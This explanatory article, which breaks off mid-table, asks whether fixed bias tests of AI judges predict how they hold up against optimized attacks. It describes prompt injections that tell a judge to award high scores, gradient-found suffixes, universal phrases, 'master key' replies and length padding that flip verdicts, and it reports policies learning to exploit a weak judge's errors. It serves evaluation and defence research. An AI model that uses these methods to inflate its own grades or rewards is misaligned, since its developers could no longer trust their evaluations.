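# Do fixed bias tests of an AI judge predict how it holds up against optimized adversaries?

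## What a fixed test of a judge measures, and what an optimizing opponent does

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates something, usually text written by another model. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang et al., 2024) describes four formats: the judge gives a score, answers yes or no, picks the better of two answers, or chooses from a longer list of options. Developers turned to AI judges because human evaluation is expensive and hard to scale. They use the verdicts to rank models on benchmarks and to train them. In training, the verdict becomes a reward, and the model being trained, called the policy, shifts towards whatever the judge scores highly.

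A judge also decides the outcome of a debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for a human to check alone. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries to maximize its probability of winning. In one illustration, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which gives the judge the relevant fact even if they had never thought about passports.

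The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. They also expected a trained model to judge most debates, because human time is expensive.

A debater is rewarded for convincing the judge, so being right helps only to the extent that the judge can recognize it. If the judge makes systematic errors, a debater can win by learning to exploit them. This failure is known as judge hacking, the term used in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's experiments, debate did not help all judges, even without judge hacking. It raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, but weaker language models gained nothing comparable in most settings, and some became less accurate.

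### Why presentation sways verdicts

A judge has to infer from an answer's text whether it is correct. Good answers often have features such as length, tidy layout, citations and a confident tone, but an author can add any of these to a wrong answer. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 AI judges on mathematics, where answers are objectively right or wrong. Persuasive wording affected all of them, and they often gave inflated scores to incorrect solutions. Even GPT-4o, the most robust, scored persuasively worded answers up to 4.2% higher.

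People have the same weakness, even when they judge a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated debates about detective stories with known culprits and rewrote one side's speeches using one of four devices: anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. Each of 369 participants judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No device had a statistically significant effect on its own, which is unsurprising because so few participants saw each one.

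Participants also chose the true culprit more often when the side accusing him spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) instead reports an advantage for the second speaker in debates between AI models, so the direction of the order effect seems to depend on the set-up.

### How a static perturbation audit works

A static perturbation audit tests for this kind of weakness by applying a fixed, hand-designed list of edits to a judge's inputs and recording how the verdicts change. The best-known suite is CALM, which covers twelve biases and was introduced in *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024). *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reran nine of CALM's tests on current judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

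The auditor starts with items whose correct verdict is known. CALM has one set of mathematics and science questions, each with a clearer and a less clear answer. It has another set of 439 questions from preference datasets, each with a preferred and a rejected response, though Lukassen and colleagues note that some of the rejected responses may be as good as the preferred ones.

The next step is to make the edits. A template is enough for some, such as swapping the order of the two answers or inserting a sentence claiming that 90% of people favour answer B. Others need a language model to rewrite the answer, for example to pad it, give it an angry or cheerful tone, or add an invented citation. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a software tool from the research organization RAND, also includes edits that change only the layout, such as blank lines and indentation.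 *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds fabricated references or professional formatting to wrong answers and leaves the correct ones plain.

The result of a bias test can depend on which answer the auditor edits. CALM mostly attaches its fake citations to the worse answer. Lukassen and colleagues also attached them to the better answer, and tested both versions on typed decision models. These are cheap judges that return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. The typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. The judges were penalizing whichever answer had the citation, so an auditor who edited only the worse answers would have mistaken this for good judgement.

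The auditor then has to confirm that each edit left the content unchanged, since otherwise a changed verdict may be correct. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), four of the seven edit types are templates that leave the body of the answer identical, and human raters checked the other three, which are rewrites by a language model. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) uses spelling and punctuation rules designed to preserve meaning but does not check every edited text. Skipping that check is probably a small risk for misspellings, but it is a larger one for rewrites. When Dev and colleagues had a model insert rule violations into records of AI agents at work, human reviewers had to correct at least one message in 14 of 16 records. An emotional rewrite can also make an explanation less clear, which gives a judge a legitimate reason to mark it down.

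Last comes the count. The flip rate is the share of tested items on which an edit changes the verdict although the correct verdict stays the same:

flip rate = items whose verdict changes ÷ items tested

Ye and colleagues report the share of verdicts that don't change, which they call the robustness rate. For GPT-4o it was 0.776 when the two answers swapped places, a flip rate of 22.4%. With 439 items, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the flip rate is about 19% to 27%. But GPT-4o also changed 7.5% of its verdicts when it received the same prompt twice. Lukassen and colleagues subtract this background rate and call the remainder the excess, which here is about 15 percentage points.

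The correction matters for interpreting Dev and colleagues' results. Their judges struggled most with layout changes on two of the three benchmarks that included them. On the student essay benchmark, however, the judges matched the expected score on only 37.5% of unedited duplicates, compared with 35% to 52.5% of items after layout changes, so layout cannot be the main cause of the low scores there. The samples were also small on three benchmarks, with ten items per test. A judge that gets eight of ten right could have a true rate anywhere from 49% to 94%.

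An audit also needs some edits that should change the verdict. A judge that always picked answer A would have a flip rate of zero on every edit except swapping the answers' order. Dev and colleagues therefore include rewrites that make a good response break the scoring rules, and CALM has a test that breaks the reasoning in the better answer.

Careful tests of this kind are informative. Lukassen and colleagues found that position bias, the best-known weakness of AI judges, has nearly vanished. The excess is at most 6 points for the language-model judges of 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges of 2024. Judges' reactions to emotional tone and citations have not weakened. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) presents another suite of twelve biases and also reports that strong judges remain susceptible to several of them. A developer who knows this can ask for each verdict with the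 answers in both orders, or remove emotional tone before judging. Whether the same figures predict how a judge holds up against a trained opponent is a separate question.

### Average error and worst case

A flip rate is an average, so it depends on which items and edits the auditor included and how many of each. For the typed decision models, Lukassen and colleagues calculated that the choice of test explained 25% of the variation in how far an edit moved the judge's probability, while the choice of model explained 1.4%. An auditor who dropped the emotional rewrites would report a much better result for the same judge.

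An optimized adversary is any process that searches for inputs the judge scores wrongly. It needs only one text that fools the judge and can discard the rest. If J(t) equals 1 when text t fools the judge and 0 otherwise, the auditor estimates the mean of J over a chosen sample, while the adversary looks for the maximum of J over every text it can write. The maximum can be 1 even when the mean is 0.001.

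Suppose that 0.1% of candidate texts fool a certain judge, and an auditor tests the judge on 1,000 items, with one text for each. The chance that none of the texts fools the judge is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A perfect record therefore shows only, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.3%, because at a higher rate at least 95% of audits would include a text that fools the judge.

If an adversary draws 1,000 candidates from the same pool and submits each to the judge, its chance of finding at least one exploit is about 63% (100% minus the auditor's 37% chance of finding none). With 5,000 candidates, it is about 99%. The table repeats the calculation for an exploit rate at the auditor's upper bound and for a judge ten times better than the example's.

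| True share of texts that fool the judge | Audit of 1,000 items finds no flip | Adversary succeeds within 1,000 draws | Adversary succeeds within 5,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 5% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 10% | 39% |

A larger audit helps, but the size needed grows in proportion to the adversary's number of draws. To keep an adversary with 1,000 draws to a 5% chance of success, the true flip rate must be below about 0.005%. To show that at 95% confidence, the auditor needs roughly 58,000 items without a single flip. For an adversary with a million draws, the auditor needs about 58 million.

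The number of draws is one form of optimization budget, the amount of search an adversary is allowed. Researchers measure this budget in queries to the judge, optimization steps, samples or computing time. An adversary's chance of success also depends on its access to the judge. The adversary in the example has black-box access, which means it sees only the judge's outputs. A white-box attacker can also use the judge's weights and gradients. With no access, an adversary could still write 1,000 candidates but would not know which one to use, so the one it submitted would again have a 0.1% chance of success.

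The calculation assumes that the draws are independent and that the adversary draws from the distribution the auditor sampled. Neither assumption is safe.

When one model writes 1,000 texts about one question, many of them will resemble each other, so the draws are unlikely to be independent. Errors also cluster by question. Lukassen and colleagues found that the prompt accounted for about 40% of the variation in whether verdicts flipped. For emotional rewrites shown to language-model judges, it accounted for 90%, which means that some rewrites flipped almost every judge and others almost none. This clustering lowers the adversary's chance of finding an error on a typical question to less than 63%, and some questions may have no error to find. An auditor who tests 1,000 items on 1,000 different questions still misses the problem 37% of the time. Clustering also offers little protection in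 training, where a policy sees many questions and can reuse a trick from one question on others.

Guided search breaks independence in the opposite direction. An adversary that learns from each reply does not have to rely on luck, so the 0.1% figure is a poor guide to how long its search will take. Flip rates also leave out information that such an adversary can use. Under four of the edits that Lukassen and colleagues tested, on 19% to 24% of prompts, the typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 but its verdict stayed the same. An auditor who counts flips records those cases as passes, but an adversary who can see the probability can tell which edits helped, keep them, and try others on top.

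Search can also find texts outside the tested distribution. The audit covered texts with padding, odd layout or a false citation, and a search may end at a text that nobody would have thought to include. The 0.3% bound does not apply there, because it describes a different population of texts. How much worse a judge does on unfamiliar text has to be measured. One example comes from the judges that researchers use to decide whether an attack on a chatbot has produced harmful output. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), many of these judges perform close to random guessing once the attacks have changed the kind of text they read.

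Some tests fall between a fixed list and a full search. Liu and colleagues screened their rewritten debates on six language models and regenerated any debate that moved no model towards the rewritten side or moved any model away from it. Their 8.6-point effect therefore comes from rhetoric that had already been lightly selected. They did not train debaters to find such rhetoric, and they leave open whether training would produce it.

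### Four ways to search

Gradient search uses the judge's weights to calculate which small changes to a text would raise its score most, makes those changes, and repeats. It requires white-box access to the judge or to a model similar enough to stand in for it.

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one the judge scores highest. It needs only black-box access, and its budget is n.

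Reinforcement learning updates the policy after each round to make high-reward outputs more likely, and whatever the policy learns about the judge stays in its weights. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a policy trained against a weaker, frozen judge, with no opponent, quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors.

In human red-teaming, people try to write inputs that fool the judge, study the failures and try again. They make far fewer attempts than a program can, but they can change their whole approach after a single failure.

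Even a small amount of selection can expose a gap between a judge's average record and its usefulness. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a judge choose the best of four responses to each of 5,000 prompts, with nobody trying to deceive it. The judge's scores correlated moderately with the reference labels overall (r = 0.47), but its choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have. Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts, while selection depends on ranking the responses to a single prompt, where the correlation was 0.27.

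## A harm classifier that resisted fixed edits and failed under gradient search

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to produce something it would normally refuse. AI judges score jailbreaks by labelling each response harmful or safe, and the share labelled harmful is the attack success rate. These judges are a useful first case, even though they do not referee debates, because a single-author preprint from June 2026 tested the same judge against fixed edits, a search over those edits and a gradient search.

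The preprint tested four judges on 596 human-labeled chatbot responses from the validation data of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The judges were HarmBench's own classifier, a model trained only to detect harmful responses, and three small chat models prompted to do the same job. Before any attack, the classifier recognized 97.4% of the harmful responses, though 16.5% of the responses it flagged were safe. Of the responses the chat models flagged, 81% to 94% were harmful, but these models recognized only 6% to 65% of all the harmful responses. The same jailbreak could therefore look strong or almost useless depending on the judge.

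The fixed edits were wrappers, which leave the harmful text intact and put harmless text around it, such as a refusal or a fictional frame. A verdict counts as flipped if the judge marked the plain response as harmful but not the edited one. The wrappers flipped 57% to 100% of the chat models' verdicts, and a single refusal sentence before the harmful text flipped 39% to 88%. The wrappers had little effect on the classifier, so the author tried two kinds of search on it.

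| Test of the classifier | What the test could add to the text | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wrappers | Wrappers from a short list | 3.4% |
| Greedy search | Wrappers from the same list | 1 of 15 (6.7%) |
| White-box gradient search | Any short string at the end | 21 of 30 (70%) |

The greedy search was tried on only 15 cases, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 30% (95% Wilson interval). The interval for the gradient search is 54% to 86%, so the gap is too large to attribute to chance. The gradient search also had the harder cases, because the author ran it only on responses the classifier had rated more than 90% likely to be harmful.

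### Why the second search found so much more

Greedy search builds an attack one edit at a time, keeping whichever edit helps most. It can only combine edits from a given list, and nearly all the edits on this list had little effect on the classifier by themselves. Combining edits helps when each one lowers the judge's score a little without changing the verdict, but few of these edits seem to have done that.

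The gradient search used the classifier's gradients to find an adversarial suffix, a short string that changes the verdict when added to a text. The suffix could be a string that no person would write. The search ran for at most 50 steps with 32 candidates per step, or 1,600 candidates per text. That is a small search, and a longer one would probably have flipped the verdict on some of the nine responses where this one failed.

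The author changed both the range of possible texts and the information guiding the search, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. An adversary who could write any string but saw only verdicts might have done much worse than 70%.

Two annotators also read 80 of the flipped texts, and all 80 still contained the harmful content. At 95% confidence, at most about 4% of the flips were legitimate changes of verdict.

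The models in the preprint were open ones run at 4-bit precision, a form of compression that might make a judge easier or harder to fool. Some of the chat models' flip rates come from as few as 16 responses, because an edit can only flip a response that the judge first recognized as harmful. Even if all 16 had flipped, the true rate could be as low as 81%. That uncertainty is tolerable in a comparison with the other judge's rate of 3.4%. The white-box access is a bigger limit on applying the result elsewhere, since most adversaries of a commercial judge do not have its weights. The 70% figure shows that the classifier had errors the wrappers could not reveal, but it is weak evidence of how easily an opponent without the weights would find them.

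### Searching within a list and stepping outside it

Newer judges have also been tested against a search over a fixed list of phrases. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a typed decision model. In its phishing test, the strongest fixed edit added forged results from earlier safety checks. With this edit, Jev passed 29% of the emails it had previously flagged, and Astra passed 33%. An adaptive search over nine phrases succeeded on 6 or 7 of 50 emails against Jev and 13 to 20 of 50 against Astra, which was worse than the best fixed edit on Jev and about as good on Astra.

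The search had at most eight queries per message, and most of its phrases came from attacks that already worked on language-model judges, so it had little chance of finding a weakness peculiar to Jev. The small number of phrases may also explain why, surprisingly, hiding the judge's probabilities from the attacker made no clear difference in the content moderation test. An attacker with so few phrases to try can get through most of the useful ones without guidance. Against Jev, the search succeeded on 5 of 50 requests with the probabilities and 4 without them; against Astra, it succeeded on 11 with them and 14 without. Successful searches on Jev did need fewer queries with the probabilities (a median of 4 instead of 6).

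Li and colleagues' results also give reason to doubt that the resistance to fixed edits reported in the June preprint extends to specialized classifiers in general. Adding one sentence that gave a harmless purpose for the email made Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier, miss 62% of the phishing it had caught before. The same kind of sentence made Prompt Guard 2, another specialized classifier, flag more attacks than before.

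The HarmBench classifier looks much weaker on a different list of fixed edits. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested it and three other safety judges on 100 responses, half of them harmful. The classifier missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form. Adding instructions to answer "safe" did not change that share, and neither did putting a harmless passage on each side of the response. A long harmless passage at the end raised it to 24%, and a much longer one raised it to 94%.

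They did this without gradients, by taking a type of edit already on their list and increasing only the length beyond the value they had first tested. An auditor who stopped at the first value would have recorded a moderate weakness.

Eiras and colleagues also found that a judge's accuracy on unedited responses poorly predicted its robustness. WildGuard was the most accurate of the four judges on unedited responses (93%) and missed 2% of the harmful ones. It missed all the harmful responses when they had the long passage added at the end or harmless text added on both sides.

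Some of the classifier's errors arose without any attempt to deceive it. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite the responses in the style of a story, and a human annotator who saw only the new versions agreed with every original label. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate still rose from 12% to 36%. Rewriting the responses as bullet points barely changed the miss rate. Jailbreaks often ask for fiction or an unusual format, so an attacker can change the kind of text a judge reads without considering the judge at all.

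### How repeated sampling collects false positives

In the errors described so far, the judge let harmful text through. The opposite error is a false positive, in which the judge flags a safe response as harmful, and it helps anyone who wants a jailbreak to score well. An attack that raises its score this way is hacking the judge, even if nobody intended it.

Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the responses the attack produced. Best-of-n jailbreaking samples responses to randomly altered versions of a request, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, then 10,000 safe responses would produce about ten false positives, and the attack would wrongly count as a success.

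*A Coin Flip for Safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures how often this happens. Its authors ran five types of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged. Only 1,437 were harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round, but its counts and the distribution of its ratings both point to 22%.)

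The paper corrects an attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. A reported rate of 90% with a precision of 22% would become about 20%. In one comparison, best-of-n had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks and the lowest after the correction, so a researcher relying on the judge would have picked the wrong attack as the strongest.

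The correction is rough and can make an attack look weaker than it is, because it leaves out harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, which nobody labelled. The number of flagged responses per request also matters. At 22% precision, one flagged response is probably a false alarm, but ten would have a 92% chance of including a harmful one if the errors were independent. The authors therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. The extra responses would be less informative if errors clustered by request.

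The success of repeated sampling is not always due to false positives. In an earlier paper from an overlapping group, *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found that repeated sampling remained effective after they corrected for judge precision, and that false positives often affected it less than they affected single samples.

There is less evidence on attacks that optimize directly on a judge's signal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes one, a gradient search that uses a judge's ratings as its reward. When this attack was run on Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge, a different judge in the study, could not tell harmful responses from safe ones. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful response above a random safe one, was 0.48, and guessing would give 0.5. Across the attacks, however, neither human ratings of harm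 nor the judges' scores rose consistently as optimization went on. If the attacks had been increasingly exploiting the judges, the scores should have risen while the human ratings stayed flat. But such a rise might not be detectable in this data, because every labelled response had already passed StrongREJECT's threshold.

That screening also affects the paper's best-known claim, that safety judges perform close to chance. Its authors tested four judges on a balanced set of 2,746 responses, on which guessing would score 50%. The HarmBench classifier reached 45% on responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on responses from a larger Gemma model. Both figures are for direct requests, with no adversarial change to the prompt, so the low accuracy cannot be the result of an attack distorting the text. A more likely cause is that StrongREJECT had flagged every response in the set, which removed the plain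 refusals that judges find easy and kept the safe responses that had already fooled one judge. Eiras and colleagues measured 83% for the same classifier on a set without that filter.

The lower figure is still relevant to an optimized adversary, because selecting cases with a judge discards those it handles well and keeps its mistakes along with the real successes. Someone then has to tell them apart. A second judge may help little, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. On responses that all the other judges had mislabelled, the remaining judge's accuracy fell to as low as 17%. Averaging the judges' scores did not produce a clear correlation with human ratings either.

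False positives can also distort comparisons between chatbots. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model with a distinctive style of safe response. Two kinds of judge often mistook that style for harm but rarely made this mistake with other models. A chatbot like that would seem less safe than its rivals only because the judge misclassified its responses more often.

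Judge error remains large even in a benchmark designed with it in mind. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated evaluator that checks for refusals, decodes disguised text and scores the content in separate steps. People labelled 859 responses to calibrate it. On responses to attacks, it still missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Ambiguous cases probably explain only part of the error, since nine reviewers who labelled the same 40 responses had a reliability of 0.88 on the final verdict. Three of the benchmark's eight chatbots appeared safer under attack than without it, and Maple and colleagues list the evaluator's behaviour among the possible reasons.

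## Learned phrases and suffixes that raise an LLM judge's score

A judge that grades quality gives an adversary more opportunities than a harm classifier does. A classifier's score matters only when it crosses a threshold, but developers use a quality judge's scores to rank and train models, so any increase helps the adversary. The adversary also has no harmful content to preserve, so it can change the answer freely.

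Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, ran the first study of such attacks on general-purpose language models acting as judges. They looked for a universal phrase, a few words that raise the score of any text when added to the end. An attacker has to find the phrase only once and can then reuse it on every later answer.

### Learning a phrase on one judge and using it on others

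The attacker in this study cannot search on the real judge, so it searches on a surrogate, a stand-in model that it controls. Raina and colleagues used FlanT5-xl, a small open model with 3 billion parameters. Their search starts with an empty phrase and tries each word in an English word list. It adds the word to a set of training texts, averages the surrogate's scores and keeps the word with the highest average. Then it looks for a second word to follow the first, and so on. If p is the phrase so far and S(x) is the score of text x, each step chooses

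next word = the w that maximizes the average of S(x + p + w) over the training texts.

The training sets were small, with 40 summaries for one benchmark and 24 chatbot replies for the other. The table shows how four-word phrases changed the surrogate's verdicts on passages not used in the search. Each result comes from a separate phrase.

| Quality the judge assessed | Average score for one answer (maximum 5) | Average chance of winning a comparison |
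|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 → 4.74 | 50.0% → 51.3% |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 → 4.35 | 50.0% → 57.1% |
| Dialogue, overall | 2.93 → 4.63 | 50.0% → 53.9% |
| Dialogue, continuity | 3.02 → 4.32 | 50.0% → 54.1% |

The two columns use different units, but Raina and colleagues also ranked each attacked text against the unattacked alternatives. Nearly every attacked text came first when the surrogate scored texts one at a time, but the attacked texts moved up only a little when it compared them in pairs.

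The scoring phrases also worked on other judges, though not reliably. They transferred well to Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 when the judge assessed the continuity of a dialogue, but less well when it assessed overall quality, and results on summaries were mixed. GPT-3.5 was more susceptible to shorter phrases, possibly because the later words of longer phrases were overfitted to the surrogate model. An adversary with no access to a judge can therefore do better than guessing, but it can't be sure a phrase will work until it tries it.

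Attacks have also often transferred between newer open models. Maloyan's PhD thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), reports transfer success rates of 50.5% to 62.6%. Because some attacks fail to transfer, a defender can benefit from combining several models. An adaptive attack that succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B alone succeeded 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven models, mostly from different families. An adversary who could search against the committee's joint verdict might do better.

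Learned phrases tend to be strings of unrelated words, so a filter can look for text that a language model finds improbable. Raina and colleagues tried this on sets in which half the texts contained an attack. The filter's best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.70 to 0.82 across the phrases. Flagging every text in such a set would give 0.67, so these scores are less impressive than they look. The researchers also warned that an adaptive attacker might get around the filter.

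### Scoring one answer or comparing two

A debate judge compares two sides, so debate would benefit if comparisons were hard to attack. Raina and colleagues give an intuitive reason they might be. A phrase can inflate a single score just by pushing the judge into some region where it wrongly gives high marks, but to win comparisons, the phrase has to work against whatever text it is compared with.

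Differences in accuracy between the surrogate's comparisons and its scores may also explain part of the gap, but not all of it. For the overall quality of summaries, its comparisons correlated much more strongly with human ratings than its scores did (0.55 against 0.25). But for the continuity of dialogue, the two correlations were almost equal (0.44 and 0.43), and the phrase still raised the score by 1.3 points while adding only four percentage points to the chance of winning.

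The result is still narrow, because Raina and colleagues tested attacks on comparison only on the surrogate, and only with universal phrases. They also tried a gradient search for such phrases but found it less effective than building them word by word. JudgeDeceiver, which Shi and colleagues published in 2024, uses gradients to optimize a string for selection. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as making the judge select a response chosen by the attacker. The search therefore rewards a string for beating rival answers rather than for scoring high in isolation. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that JudgeDeceiver outperformed manually written attacks in several settings, including training from AI feedback.

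JudgeDeceiver shows that having a judge compare answers does not in itself protect it from attack. It doesn't show that comparison is as easy to attack as scoring, which would require running the same search with the same budget on both formats. The original finding still holds for universal phrases and modest searches. Comparisons can also fail badly without a search tailored to each question. Null models, which return the same answer to every question, have achieved high win rates on leaderboards that use comparisons.

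Li, Xu and colleagues tested both scoring and comparison on translation. Their strongest attack succeeded 94.6% of the time against scoring and 51.1% against comparison, but the two figures measure different things. An attack on scoring succeeds if it raises the score at all, after a correction for any change in the answer's quality. An attack on comparison succeeds if the judge fails to pick a reference answer over the attacked one. A judge that guessed would fail 50% of the time, so a 51.1% failure rate is poor.

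The gap between scoring and comparing answers also varies by task. In the 2025 results, the same attack on translation succeeded every time when OpenChat-3.5 scored answers and 28% of the time when it compared them. On code generation, the attack succeeded every time against Mistral-7B in both formats.

Adding candidates lowered the attacked answer's chance of coming first, with the sharpest drop between two candidates and three. Some of the decline is expected by chance, because a judge choosing at random would pick the attacked answer 50% of the time from two candidates, 33% from three and 10% from ten.

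### When a fixed attack beats a search

The August 2026 version of RobustJudge, a test framework by Li, Xu and colleagues, covers 15 attacks (eight fixed and seven optimized), eight defences and 13 judges. Most of the fixed attacks are prompt injections, which add text to the answer that is meant to direct the judge. For example, some tell the judge to give a high score, and others imitate an evaluation that has already reached a favourable conclusion.

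In the main test, a fixed attack that combines several of these injections came first on all four judges and all three measures of success. The best optimized attacks were black-box searches in which a language model rewrites the answer and uses feedback to improve it. White-box searches and searches through a word list did poorly on every judge.

This reverses the HarmBench result, in which the classifier resisted fixed wrappers but not a gradient search. One reason is that Li, Xu and colleagues limited every search to a fixed number of iterations, and they say their results do not describe an unconstrained attacker. They also found that the white-box attacks transferred poorly between models. The fixed attack also benefited from past searches, because people had already developed well-known prompt injections by trial and error against earlier models. A bias suite built from changes of tone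 or layout does not have that advantage.

The result of a fixed test also depends heavily on the prompt template, the instructions that tell the judge how to evaluate an answer. In the 2025 results, one injection succeeded 6.7% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B under a plain template and 73.3% under one from Google. Against Mistral-7B, changing the template raised the same injection's success rate from 37.5% to 96.3%. An auditor who tests a judge under one template therefore learns little about the same model under another.

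Li, Xu and colleagues used this sensitivity to build a more robust template. They adjusted one component at a time, such as the role or the evaluation criteria, and kept the changes that made an injection less successful. The new template cut that injection's success rate against Mistral-7B to 14.2% and also helped against two other fixed attacks. They did not report a new search against the improved template, so it is unknown how well it resists an attacker who adapts to it.

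Their tests of defences show that a low average success rate can hide attacks that still work, which are the ones an attacker would choose. Retokenization, which breaks words into unusual pieces before the text reaches the judge, had the lowest average attack success rate in the 2025 results, at 16.7% across all 15 attacks. But the combined injection still succeeded 100% of the time, and an attack with an empty answer succeeded 90% of the time. In the 2026 version, retokenization also preserved only about 30% of the judge's normal behaviour on clean answers.

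### A commercial judge that resisted the fixed attacks

Li, Xu and colleagues also tested two commercial judges on Alibaba's PAI platform, PAI-Judge and the stronger PAI-Judge-Plus, which they could access only through the public interface. In their worked example, the answer to a translation task was irrelevant and deserved a score near zero.

The first seven attacks were five simple injections, all five together, and a long irrelevant ending. The overall score was 2.0 each time. An auditor would have recorded seven passes and might reasonably have concluded that the platform had solved the problem.

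Text from PAIR, one of the black-box searches, also failed by itself. When the long ending was added to the PAIR text, the overall score rose to 8.0. The average of the judge's scores on separate criteria rose to 9.5, compared with 1.0 or 2.0 for the fixed attacks. The combination worked on both judges, although PAI-Judge-Plus required a much longer ending. Li, Xu and colleagues reported the weakness to the platform's team before publishing.

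The August 2026 version describes this as a study of a single instance. It proves that the weakness existed but doesn't show how often the attack would work on other answers. Neither the search nor the long ending had succeeded alone, so an auditor who ran a fixed list and an optimized attack without combining them could have missed the problem. Length mattered here, as it did for the HarmBench classifier, and PAI-Judge-Plus would have passed a test with one short ending.

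### Generic strings that pass as correct answers

Some fixed tests uncover serious errors without any search. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined judges that decide whether an answer is correct and whose verdicts can serve as training rewards. The test replaced the answer with a "master key", a short generic reply that contains no solution. Accepting it is therefore a false positive, with no need to settle whether an edit changed the answer's quality.

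A bias suite can easily miss a judge's weakness to master keys, because it usually starts from real answers, while master keys test whether the judge detects that there is no answer to grade. They are also easy to find and reuse, which makes them particularly dangerous in training, where rewarding a reply encourages the policy to repeat it.

The paper also introduces Master-RM, a family of judges that resist master keys. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, reached 95.2% and 86.8% accuracy on two public benchmarks, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The paper recommends these judges as safe to use in training, citing the master-key results, agreement with GPT-4o and human verdicts, and benchmark accuracy. The results of these fixed tests are good reasons to prefer Master-RM to a judge that accepts empty replies, but they don't show whether a policy trained against Master-RM would find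 a different string that fools it.

### Predicting the level and the ranking

A fixed test could be useful by predicting how much damage an optimized attack will do to a judge. Even if it got the amount wrong, it could still correctly rank judges by vulnerability, which would be enough for a developer choosing between them.

The 2025 RobustJudge results allow a rough check of both. The table below, calculated from the paper's appendix, gives the average change in score, on a ten-point scale, for translations by Qwen2.5-7B. The searches are three black-box methods that rewrite the answer.

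| Judge | Five simple injections, average | Combined injection | Three searches, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.5 | +4.9 | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.1 | +1.8 | +5.3 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | +0.8 | +3.2 | +4.1 |
| Mistral-7B | +1.9 | +3.9 | +5.0 |

The simple injections badly underestimated how much an attack could raise scores. Llama-3.1-8B seemed to give lower scores to attempts at manipulation, yet its scores rose by 4.0 points under search, even though the rewritten translations were of lower measured quality. The judges' robustness ranking held only in part. Llama-3.1-8B had the smallest increase under search, but by a negligible margin, and Qwen2.5-7B went from second most robust to least. The success rates suggest that each test used about 30 answers, so small differences between judges mean little.

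The combined injection was a much better guide to how much the searches would inflate scores, at least for three of the four judges. It would have misled a developer about which judges were most vulnerable, because it affected Qwen2.5-7B least and the searches inflated that judge's scores most. These results also limit the 2026 version's finding that the fixed attack outperformed the searches, since here the searches raised scores more on every judge except Llama-3.1-8B.

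Maloyan's thesis, dated October 2026, is more favourable to fixed tests. He tested five judges with 200 prompts each across four tasks. Of the three fixed attacks, the basic injection gives the judge a direct command, and the other two distract it with rare words or misleading context. The adaptive attack is an evolutionary search that changes individual words and paraphrases whole passages, keeping the versions that work best.

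| Judge | Basic injection | Best of three fixed attacks | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1% | 60.1% | 58.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.5% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
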